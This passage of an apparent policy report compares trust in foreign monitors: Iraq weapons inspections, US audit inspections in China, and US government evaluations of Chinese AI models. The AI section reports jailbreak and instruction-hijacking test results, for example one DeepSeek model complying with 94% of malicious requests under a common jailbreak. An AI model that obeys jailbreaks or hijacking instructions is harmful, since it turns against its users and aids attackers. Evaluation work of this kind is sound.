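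The change in funding was smaller than it looked because, as Ekeus pointed out in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities*, Iraqi money had paid for UNSCOM too. He added that UNSCOM's borrowed staff had the same contractual duties as other UN field staff. The more important changes were ending staff loans and controlling intelligence.

Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence on where to look, but UNMOVIC would not trade information with them. He would dismiss any inspector who also worked for another agency. UNMOVIC might still have to tell intelligence services what it wanted to know. In 2010 Blix admitted that the inspectors had probably also told the services whether their tips had led to anything.

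A stricter rule would have had a drawback. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American non-profit, argued that sharing information in both directions had been critical to many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s. Governments can give better tips if they learn which earlier ones were wrong.

### Who accepted the new inspectors

The Council approved UNMOVIC by eleven votes to none, but Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstained. Ekeus thought the three permanent members objected mainly to unclear terms for lifting sanctions and had hardly any problem with the weapons inspections. The debate broadly supports him. Lavrov welcomed a body that would be "truly answerable to the Council", and France's ambassador praised its professional basis, but both criticised the terms on sanctions.

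By June 2000 the Council had approved UNMOVIC's organisational plan. Russia had reservations and said it would wait to see how Blix carried out the plan. In November 2002 the Council voted unanimously to give the inspectors stronger powers. The reforms probably made that vote easier, but the United States was threatening war by then, and other members had good reason to prefer inspections.

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. Blix expected Iraq to check whether the new inspectors were truly international, but thought it cared more about sanctions and American and British bombing. In June 2001 he said Iraq had been expecting the sanctions to collapse without inspections, according to RFE/RL. Iraq invited the inspectors back in September 2002. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that the main reason was the American military build-up. The staffing rules had not changed since Iraq first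 refused, so they cannot explain the invitation.

According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2003), Iraqi officials had been calling the inspectors independent professionals, but stopped when they faced reports of poor cooperation. An adviser to Saddam then revived the accusation that the inspectors were spies. The commentary was hostile to Iraq, so its account of the timing may be unreliable.

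Iraq's suspicion was partly a pretext, but it also had a real basis. *Seeking the Truth* (Powell, 2004) reports that Blix thought Saddam had valid reason to fear that inspectors would pass on what they learned about Iraq's conventional weapons and so provide targets for a future attack. Three years of new rules could not guarantee that every foreign agency would follow them, and American officials had reportedly already deceived UNSCOM's own chairmen.

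### Why acceptance did not prevent war

The reforms were meant to show that the inspectors did not serve Washington, but American officials had their own doubts about what inspectors could find. According to the Washington Institute, they thought inspections could check an honest declaration but could not uncover what Iraq had chosen to hide in such a large country.

Recent history supported them, because Iraq had denied in 1991 that it had a biological weapons programme, and UNSCOM did not establish that this was false until 1995. The inspectors also had trouble proving that weapons were gone. They compared what Iraq said it had owned with what it said it had used or destroyed, and treated any gap as a possible hidden stock. But Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 without keeping complete records. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that he had overestimated how well Iraq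 kept records.

Bayes' rule shows why cleaner staffing could not remove this doubt. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a country has hidden weapons. It trusts the inspectors completely, but thinks that they would miss the weapons nine times out of ten. If they find nothing, its confidence that there are weapons falls only to

(0.80 × 0.90) ÷ (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 1) = 0.72 ÷ 0.92, or about 78%.

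If it thought the inspectors would find hidden weapons half the time, the same result would lower its confidence to about 67%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that inspectors' honesty and their ability to detect weapons are separate problems. New rules on money and staff can persuade a government that inspectors are honest, but only better access, tools or information can persuade it that they would find hidden weapons.

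More time might have helped, since repeated searches that find nothing are stronger evidence than a single search. UNMOVIC had less than four months before it withdrew on 18 March 2003. Blix believed that only the Council could authorise an attack, while the United States held that it needed no further decision from the Council. The inspectors were independent but had no say in that dispute. Blix blamed political leaders more than the intelligence services for the war, according to Brookings' *Blix Blames Politicians, Not Intelligence, for Iraq*.

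### True accusations and convenient ones

Accusers who dislike a monitor's findings may say it serves a foreign sponsor whether or not the sponsor really uses the monitor or influences its findings. The accusation can therefore be both convenient and true. In February 1999 an American spokesman dismissed the reports about UNSCOM as useful only to Saddam's propaganda. The reports were useful to Saddam, but their central charge was largely right.

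When monitors really do depend on foreign sponsors, funding and staffing rules can resolve the accusation by ending that dependence. UNMOVIC no longer had inspectors on loan from governments, so Council members who disliked that arrangement had one less reason to object. The same rules do little when the accusation is a convenient way to discredit unwelcome findings, because the monitors keep producing those findings. Golos gave up its foreign money but went on documenting violations, and the authorities found other grounds to act against it.

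Outsiders can better judge whether an accuser is sincere by watching how the accuser responds after the monitor fixes the problem. A sincere critic should ease off, or keep to the same complaint if the fix was incomplete, while someone who wants to silence the monitor will tend to change the complaint. Russia's treatment of Golos from 2013 to 2025 fits the second pattern well. Iraq is harder to classify, because it had both real grounds for fear and strong reasons to avoid inspections.

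It also matters whether the accuser objects to similar ties elsewhere. Russia backs the election observers that the Commonwealth of Independent States sends to other countries, so its objection to Golos was not to foreign-backed election monitoring in general.

Whether a reform helps AI evaluators depends on whom it is meant to persuade. New funding rules will probably not win over a government whose own company has just failed a test. But a third government deciding whether to buy the model could reasonably ask about loaned staff, free computing power and who else can see the test data.

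Giving up foreign money can also create a new dependence. Golos's regional group eventually took grants from the administration of a president whose elections the movement monitored. If a government publicly named the funders it would accept and then rejected an AI evaluator with those funders, other governments would have better evidence that money was never its main objection.

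## US inspections of audit firms in China

Iraq readmitted weapons inspectors mainly because the United States was preparing for war. In 2022 China, under a financial threat, admitted American inspectors it had obstructed for more than a decade. The inspectors still worked for an American regulator, but the consequences of refusing them had changed, as had the rules on what they could see and take away.

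The inspectors came from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the US Congress created in 2002. The PCAOB checks the accounting firms that audit companies by interviewing their staff and reading their work papers, which record the evidence behind each audit. It does this in more than 50 jurisdictions, because many foreign companies that sell shares in New York use auditors at home.

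### Why China refused

About 200 Chinese companies, worth about $1.3 trillion in total, traded on American exchanges in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Their investors relied on auditors whose work American regulators could not fully inspect.

China's main grounds for refusing were national sovereignty and "state secrets", according to the law firm WilmerHale. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) restricted foreign access to audit documents, citing national security. The two countries signed a limited agreement in 2013 and began a pilot inspection programme in 2016, but the PCAOB soon judged its access insufficient.

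China said that it had never refused to cooperate. The CSRC's chairman told Caixin Global (2020) that work papers could go abroad through regulators if they met confidentiality rules, and that joint inspections were common practice elsewhere. In August 2020 China sent the PCAOB a fourth version of its proposal for joint inspections, according to the State Council of China. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about who would control an inspection, which matters because a regulator that needs the host country's consent to open a file can't be sure of seeing the worst ones.

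Each side also doubted the other's motives. The CSRC complained in May 2020 that an American bill on the subject directly targeted China and politicised securities regulation, Xinhua reported. Two years later YJ Fischer, an official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), questioned whether audit papers contained any national security information, according to a summary by the Beijing lawyer Li Shoushuang.

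### The threat of delisting

That bill became the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. It requires the PCAOB to decide each year whether a foreign government is stopping it from "completely" inspecting audit firms. After three consecutive findings that one is, the SEC must ban trading in the shares of companies that use the affected auditors. The PCAOB made its first such finding against China in 2021, so the bans would have begun in 2024. By the summer of 2022, the Senate had passed a bill to bring them forward by a year.

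Fischer had suggested that companies China considered too sensitive to inspect could leave the American market, and the rest could then comply. To some extent this happened. WilmerHale's *Three Reasons the PCAOB's Agreement With China May Not Have Changed the* (2022) noted that the companies with the most sensitive data had already chosen to delist, which might make China more permissive about the others. But the PCAOB could still inspect past audits of the companies that had left.

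On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed an agreement. According to the PCAOB, its chair, Erica Williams, later said that access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". Williams had reason to flatter Congress, but the timing supports her claim. Years of negotiation had produced a failed pilot, and full inspections began within two years of the Act. China's earlier proposals suggest that it would have allowed some kind of inspection anyway, so the threat probably affected the terms of inspection more than whether China allowed it.

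### Two descriptions of one agreement

Neither side published the text, reportedly at China's request. Each described it to its own public, and CFO Brew (2022) noted that the descriptions did not match:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing firms and files** | The PCAOB has "sole discretion" and takes no Chinese input | The two sides coordinate inspection plans in advance |
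| **Obtaining papers** | Inspectors see complete papers and keep what they need | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and hand them over |
| **Sensitive data** | No redactions, with "view only" procedures for some data | Chinese data laws apply, and the regulators must agree on how to protect personal data |
| **Interviews** | The PCAOB has direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |

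The view-only procedures let inspectors read certain data, such as personal details, but not take it with them. The PCAOB had used similar procedures in other countries, according to Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*.

The Congressional Research Service worried that China could use its role to delay investigations, steer inspectors away from state-owned companies or declare documents secret. It also noted that the inspectors had to work from Hong Kong, away from most of the auditors. Global Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the CSRC was arranging for companies and auditors to move papers from the mainland to Hong Kong.

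### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong from September to November 2022. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. A PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022) from that December describes how they tested each promise:

- **Selection.** The PCAOB picked the two firms by its usual method and told the Chinese authorities only after the agreement was signed. It deliberately chose some audits of the kinds that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. It started with five audits and later added three, one of them because a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork.
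- **Papers.** Inspectors read thousands of pages on site. They asked for copies in two batches, halfway through and at the end, and China met both deadlines.
- **Testimony.** Four days before the signing, the PCAOB gave the CSRC a list of witnesses for its separate investigations of possible violations. The CSRC arranged for them to appear, and the PCAOB finished taking testimony on schedule.

On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had been given complete access and withdrew its 2021 finding. The withdrawal reset the three-year clock (Mondaq) and removed the immediate threat of delisting for about 200 companies, including Alibaba (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022, *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access*).

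The CSRC welcomed the decision but kept to its own account of the inspections in *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question Regarding Progress In China-U.S* (2022). It said that the two sides had planned them together, that the Americans had received the papers through the Chinese regulator, and that Chinese officials had taken part in the interviews.

The details favour the American account of how files were selected, since the PCAOB could hardly have cleared a file with Beijing in advance if it learned of the reason to inspect it only on the first day. But they favour the Chinese account of the logistics, because even the PCAOB says that the CSRC produced the witnesses and transferred the documents.

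The two regulators' statements about sensitive data are harder to reconcile. The PCAOB said that China had withheld and redacted nothing, while the CSRC said that it had given "proper treatment" to some personal data. Both could be true if inspectors read the full papers on site and took away treated copies, but outsiders can't check this without the text of the agreement.

Secrecy may even have helped, because each government could more easily tell its public that it had conceded little when nobody could look up the wording. Transparency about methods helped outsiders find the errors in Bolivia, but the US and China accepted this arrangement without publishing its terms.

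### Seven of eight audits fell short

In its first reports, in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies at both firms, in seven of the eight audits (88%), according to Nicodemus in Compliance Week. The PCAOB called the rates "unacceptable". The Accountant explained that a deficiency of this kind means the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The company's accounts may still be accurate.

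Eight audits are too few to judge a whole country's auditors, especially as the PCAOB looks for risky audits to inspect. It had also said in December that the number and type of problems were similar to those in other first inspections around the world. The two firms still mattered because they had 40% of the market for auditing American-listed companies with auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. The PCAOB expected to have inspected firms with 99% of that market by the end of 2023.

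Penalties followed in some cases. In March 2024 the PCAOB punished three partners at KPMG's Chinese firm, according to a headline in Caixin.

The poor results also made the PCAOB's claim of access more believable. An American investor might have suspected the PCAOB of declaring success to avoid delistings that would also hurt American shareholders, or China of showing inspectors only files without problems. Either suspicion would have been stronger if nearly every audit had passed. But China could still have hidden a few politically sensitive papers while letting inspectors find ordinary bad auditing.

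### Acceptance without trust

None of this required China to believe that the inspectors had good motives. A government can admit an inspector it distrusts if refusing would do it more harm than it expects from the inspection. That expected harm is the chance that the inspector misuses what it sees, multiplied by the damage the misuse would do.

Suppose that a government thinks there is a 90% chance of misuse. Misuse would cost it 150 units if inspectors could see and take everything, but only 40 if the rules kept the worst secrets from leaving. The numbers are illustrative:

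| | Refusing costs 20 | Refusing costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **No protection:** expected harm 0.9 × 150 = 135 | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Secrets protected:** expected harm 0.9 × 40 = 36 | Refuse | Admit |

A government this suspicious will admit the inspectors only if both the threat and the protection are in place. If it put the chance of misuse at only 10%, the expected harm would be at most 15, and it would admit them in all four cases. Pressure and secrecy rules can therefore substitute for trust, but only while they stay in place.

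China's position in 2022 looks like the bottom right-hand cell. Refusing inspections put companies worth $1.3 trillion at risk, while the view-only procedures, the CSRC's control of document transfers and the departure of the most sensitive companies all limited what inspectors might learn. This reading is based on what officials did and said, since nobody measured how much they trusted the PCAOB.

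Some Chinese experts remained uneasy even after the inspections went smoothly. Che and Zuo (2023) warned in *Research on data security in China-US stock audit cooperation* that important data could leave the country and that American regulators could then pass it on to others. Such fears can be justified, as they were when intelligence from UNSCOM, the UN inspectors, reached Washington.

### How reciprocal was it?

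Chinese officials said that the agreement rested on a "principle of equivalence", under which each side may inspect relevant firms in the other country, according to CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022). However, the inspections that both regulators described in 2022 were all US inspections of firms in China. China had little reason to inspect American audit firms, because American companies rarely list their shares in China.

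The threat was also one-sided. The United States could exclude Chinese companies from a stock market 2.6 times as large as those of China and Hong Kong combined, and China had no comparable penalty for American auditors. The agreement's equal wording may still have mattered, because it let Beijing present the deal as cooperation between peers rather than submission to a foreign law it had publicly opposed. Reciprocity may therefore help a government save face, but this case can't show whether it makes inspectors behave better.

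### The position in 2026

The agreement has lasted four years, but some American officials have doubts about it. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance on audit*). The PCAOB can make a new finding whenever it thinks China is obstructing it, without waiting for its annual review.

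In October the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the agency. According to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026), he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing. The Shanghai inspections were a change from 2022, when American inspectors had to work from Hong Kong.

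The threat of delisting could become less effective if Washington also used delisting for other purposes. In July 2026 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC to restrict access to American markets for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026). Good audits would not get a company off that list. If Chinese companies expect to lose their listings whatever their auditors do, China has less reason to keep letting inspectors in.

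### What would be missing for AI

The threat would have little effect on an AI developer that doesn't need the inspecting country's market. A Chinese company can publish an open-weight model and gain users abroad without selling shares or opening an office there. The European Union has many customers and legally requires evaluations, so it has some leverage over developers that want to sell there. A smaller country could usually threaten only to stop buying, and a developer might accept losing those sales.

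In July 2026, an American delegation without such leverage failed to get meetings with some of China's leading technology companies, according to *The Uninvited Inspectors* (Wang, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site. The delegation was from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its visit is only partly comparable to the audit inspections, because the commission had no inspection powers and had recently called for tighter export controls. The companies had little to gain from meeting it and some reason to fear what it would recommend.

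Secrets would also be harder to protect in AI evaluations. The PCAOB wanted to know whether auditors had done their work, so it could accept view-only access to some personal data. An AI evaluator may need to examine a company's most valuable secrets, its model's weights and training methods. The nearest equivalent to view-only access is the secure enclave that Singapore's institute used to test a Google model, but both sides still have to trust the hardware. A company with sensitive papers could delist from New York so that others could comply, but letting the most sensitive AI models opt out would exclude the ones that most need testing.

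The PCAOB also had a counterpart in Beijing that could make auditors hand over papers and send witnesses. Many governments have no body with that power over AI developers. AI evaluators also lack a long-established inspection method like the one the PCAOB could point to when China complained of being singled out, so a developer that failed an evaluation could more easily reply that the foreign evaluator had made up the test.

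## US government tests of Chinese AI models

American inspectors could not examine an auditor's files in China until Beijing agreed. AI testers often need no such agreement, because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, three leading Chinese developers, publish their models' weights. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloads the weights and runs the models on its own cloud servers. Any other government with enough computing power can do the same and compare results. But it can't repeat all of CAISI's work, because CAISI keeps some of its tests secret and mostly compares the Chinese models with American ones that nobody can download.

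### Five reports in ten months

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told it to evaluate leading Chinese models. It published its first results, on three DeepSeek models, that September. In December it reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and the following May CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July 2026 it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and, jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST has since posted an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

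| Chinese model | Compared with | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss; Anthropic's Opus 4 | 19, of which 13 measured performance | The best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 and the three DeepSeek models | 8 for capability, plus a censorship test | The best Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than V3.1 |
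| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 | 9 for capability, plus a cost comparison | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and V4 Pro | 9 for capability, plus security and safeguards | About as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 and the best American models at hacking | 2, both on hacking | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average; the best American models reached 28.5 |

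The widest gaps in the first report were in security. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

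Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in 2026. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it, although attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model worked sooner on it than on closed American models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

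Some of CAISI's findings favour the Chinese developers. In 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, whereas in 2025 it had found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. Even a government that suspects CAISI of hostility can largely accept the favourable findings.

### How test scores become months

CAISI's best-known figure is the eight-month lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro. To estimate it, CAISI used item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare students who answer questions of unequal difficulty. The method treats each AI model as a student and each task as a question. It gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is then

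1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It gave equal weight to each of five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field.

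CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

In the last step, CAISI compares V4 Pro's release date with that of GPT-5, an American model with about the same ability. GPT-5 came out about eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models over time, and the American line is roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

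V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. By CAISI's figures, American models had gained roughly 460 points in eight months, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests matters much more. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results. This would rule out picking tests afterwards to make DeepSeek look bad, but outsiders have to take CAISI's word for it. Publishing the list before testing would let them verify the claim.

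The GLM-5.2 assessment also left out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points. GLM-5.2's six-month lag is therefore not directly comparable with V4 Pro's eight-month lag, and the two-month difference doesn't prove that Chinese developers were catching up.

A single ability score also hides large differences between skills. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but did much worse at hacking. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only about four months at hacking, which is broadly consistent with the British institute's estimate of four to seven months. The estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is less certain because it comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks.

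### Public tests and secret tests

A benchmark can become unreliable once its questions are public. Developers train models on text from the internet, and if the questions and answers are in it, a model may reproduce an answer from that text instead of working it out. To address this, CAISI includes tests that developers have not seen.

Two of the nine tests of V4 Pro were of this kind. CAISI built PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation owns the other, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles that it may have shown to a few outsiders. CAISI's scores, in per cent, were:

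| Test | Open to outsiders? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
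| Mathematics (average of three tests) | Yes | 98 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points on each of the two non-public tests. Of the seven public tests, it is ahead on four, slightly behind on two and well behind only on the hacking test, where CAISI estimated its score from a sample of the tasks. A government that could run only the public tests might conclude that DeepSeek's claim of a two-month lag was about right, except for hacking.

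V4 Pro scored 74% on the public software test and only 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%, so V4 Pro's drop is poor evidence that DeepSeek in particular trained its model on the public questions. PortBench may be harder, or may test something that large American models do well. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the tasks.

The detailed description of PortBench that CAISI has promised would help outsiders judge what the test measures, but would not let them check the scores. CAISI could also publish old tasks as it replaces them, and let a sceptical government run the secret test inside a secure enclave like the one Singapore's institute used. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for this kind of work.

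The secrecy also has a weak point, because CAISI used outside cloud services to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its GLM-5.2 assessment. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so their developers never received the questions. There is no sign that anyone kept the questions sent through the cloud services, but a suspicious government could reasonably ask what prevented it.

### What counts as censorship

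Testing for censorship takes more judgement than testing whether software works, because someone has to decide whether an answer about Tiananmen Square is censored. For its first report, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It concluded that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The absolute rates were modest. V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

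American officials probably helped write the questions. Two months before the report, Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) described a government memo on a standard set of questions, in Chinese and English, that the State and Commerce Departments were using to test how closely Chinese models followed Beijing's positions. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and has acknowledged building private tests with other federal agencies, though it may not have used the questions described in the memo.

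CAISI explained its scoring more fully when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. A model's "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of party talking points that its answers agree with, averaged across questions. If a question has four talking points and the answer agrees with one, the answer scores 25%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

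This measures agreement, although CAISI calls it a measure of censorship. A flat refusal to discuss a subject is the plainest form of censorship, but it would presumably score zero because it agrees with nothing. Refusals are common. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports tests of three Chinese chatbots on around 30 topics, in which DeepSeek's chatbot refused most often. The chatbots also gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin, whereas CAISI found large differences between languages. The two sets of tests used different models and questions, so both results could be right.

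Results also vary with how the tester asks. In the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek says Xi Jinping is a dictator* (2025), a researcher questioned DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and got answers that openly contradicted Beijing's positions. The news-rating company NewsGuard tested R1 around the same time and reached a very different conclusion.

A government that distrusts Washington might object most to what CAISI chose to test. CAISI checked American and Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese government, but a fair comparison would also check both for agreement with the US government. Chang, Weener and colleagues came closer to this in *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025). They asked DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, xAI's Grok and France's Mistral to rate six world leaders on four policy areas, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable).

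DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, and higher still in simplified Chinese, but it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi and rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. All four models rated Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably. Mistral did not especially favour Macron, and Grok rated Zelenskyy highly despite its owner Elon Musk's views at the time.

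Chang and colleagues suggest two causes that a score can't separate: training text, much of it Western and in English, and deliberate rules. DeepSeek's written reasoning gave some evidence of rules. It often included mentions of avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang that did not come up in the final answer. The study covers opinions of leaders rather than facts about history, so it neither confirms nor refutes CAISI's result. It does support the narrower claim that DeepSeek leans towards Beijing compared with Western models, particularly in Chinese.

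CAISI has since stopped publishing this kind of result. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that the latest evaluations left out such results, although the AI Action Plan had asked for them.

### "American vs. adversary AI"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the first report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, CAISI stressed that its results were preliminary and did not endorse any product.

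CAISI's scores support Lutnick's claim of American dominance in hacking, where GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 by 73.5% to 40% on one test, but not in every area. V3.1 came within a point of GPT-5 on a test of general knowledge and beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* pointed out that DeepSeek had just released a newer model, V3.2, which CAISI had not tested.

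Even a foreign official who dismisses Lutnick's words as politics could worry about CAISI's formal duties. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and has renamed the centre to match. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include evaluating "adversary" systems, guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". A government thinking of regulating American models would be relying on an evaluator whose job includes arguing against such rules.

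CAISI also does not fully control what it publishes. Its new head, Collin Burns, left in April 2026 after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Khanna cited press reports that the White House had ousted both men and that CAISI had been unable to publish some assessments because officials intervened. If officials can hold reports back, the published ones may mislead even if every number in them is correct. Khanna wants more testing of Chinese propaganda, so he is not defending the Chinese companies.

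### Reactions in China

DeepSeek and the Chinese government do not seem to have published a detailed reply to any of the five reports. When reporters asked about the 2025 memo on censorship tests, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond. The Chinese embassy did not address the memo but said China was building an AI governance system that balanced development and security.

Chinese ministries have answered other American accusations forcefully. American officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. China's commerce ministry denied this and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. A foreign ministry spokesperson called on Washington to stop its "unfounded accusations and smears", The Next Web's *China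 rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reported. Those replies concern alleged theft rather than test scores, so they don't show what Beijing thinks of CAISI's methods. Beijing's silence about the tests doesn't mean that it accepts them.

The Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* (2026) was more explicit about American motives. It translated a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which urged the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The journal's introduction said that American talk of security threats ultimately served to lobby for suppressing China. That judgement concerns a think tank, but a reader who accepts it would probably say the same of CAISI.

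China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a rival figure, putting the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. Five months earlier, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* had drawn the opposite conclusion from CAISI's report on V4 Pro. A gap in scores can't be compared directly with a gap in months, because when the best models all score above 90% on a test, 3 percentage points can represent many months of progress.

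China's government does not appear to have published an evaluation of American models comparable to CAISI's evaluation of Chinese ones. China has begun to build its own safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Chinese testers would have less access than CAISI, because the strongest American models are closed and their owners can refuse access. They could download gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and run the same tests on it that CAISI used.

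### How others used the results

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that supporters in Washington of a ban on DeepSeek on government devices cited the first report. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers took comfort from figures like the eight-month estimate until July 2026, when Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. A week later, the joint British and American study found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at hacking. Both results can be true, because people who vote on chat answers aren't testing whether a model can break into a network.

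Little public evidence shows that third countries have based decisions on CAISI's reports. International digital-policy sites reported the findings with little comment, as in CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Britain went furthest by helping test Kimi K3, but because it is a close American ally, its agreement would not reassure a government that distrusts both countries.

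Some Europeans have tested DeepSeek with their own questions. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an Estonian report that found DeepSeek inserting official Chinese positions, unprompted, into answers about Russia's war in Ukraine. Separately, Policy Genome asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war. DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. Questions about the war matter more to Estonia than questions about Chinese history would, but neither study replicates CAISI's test.

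### What a sceptical government could verify

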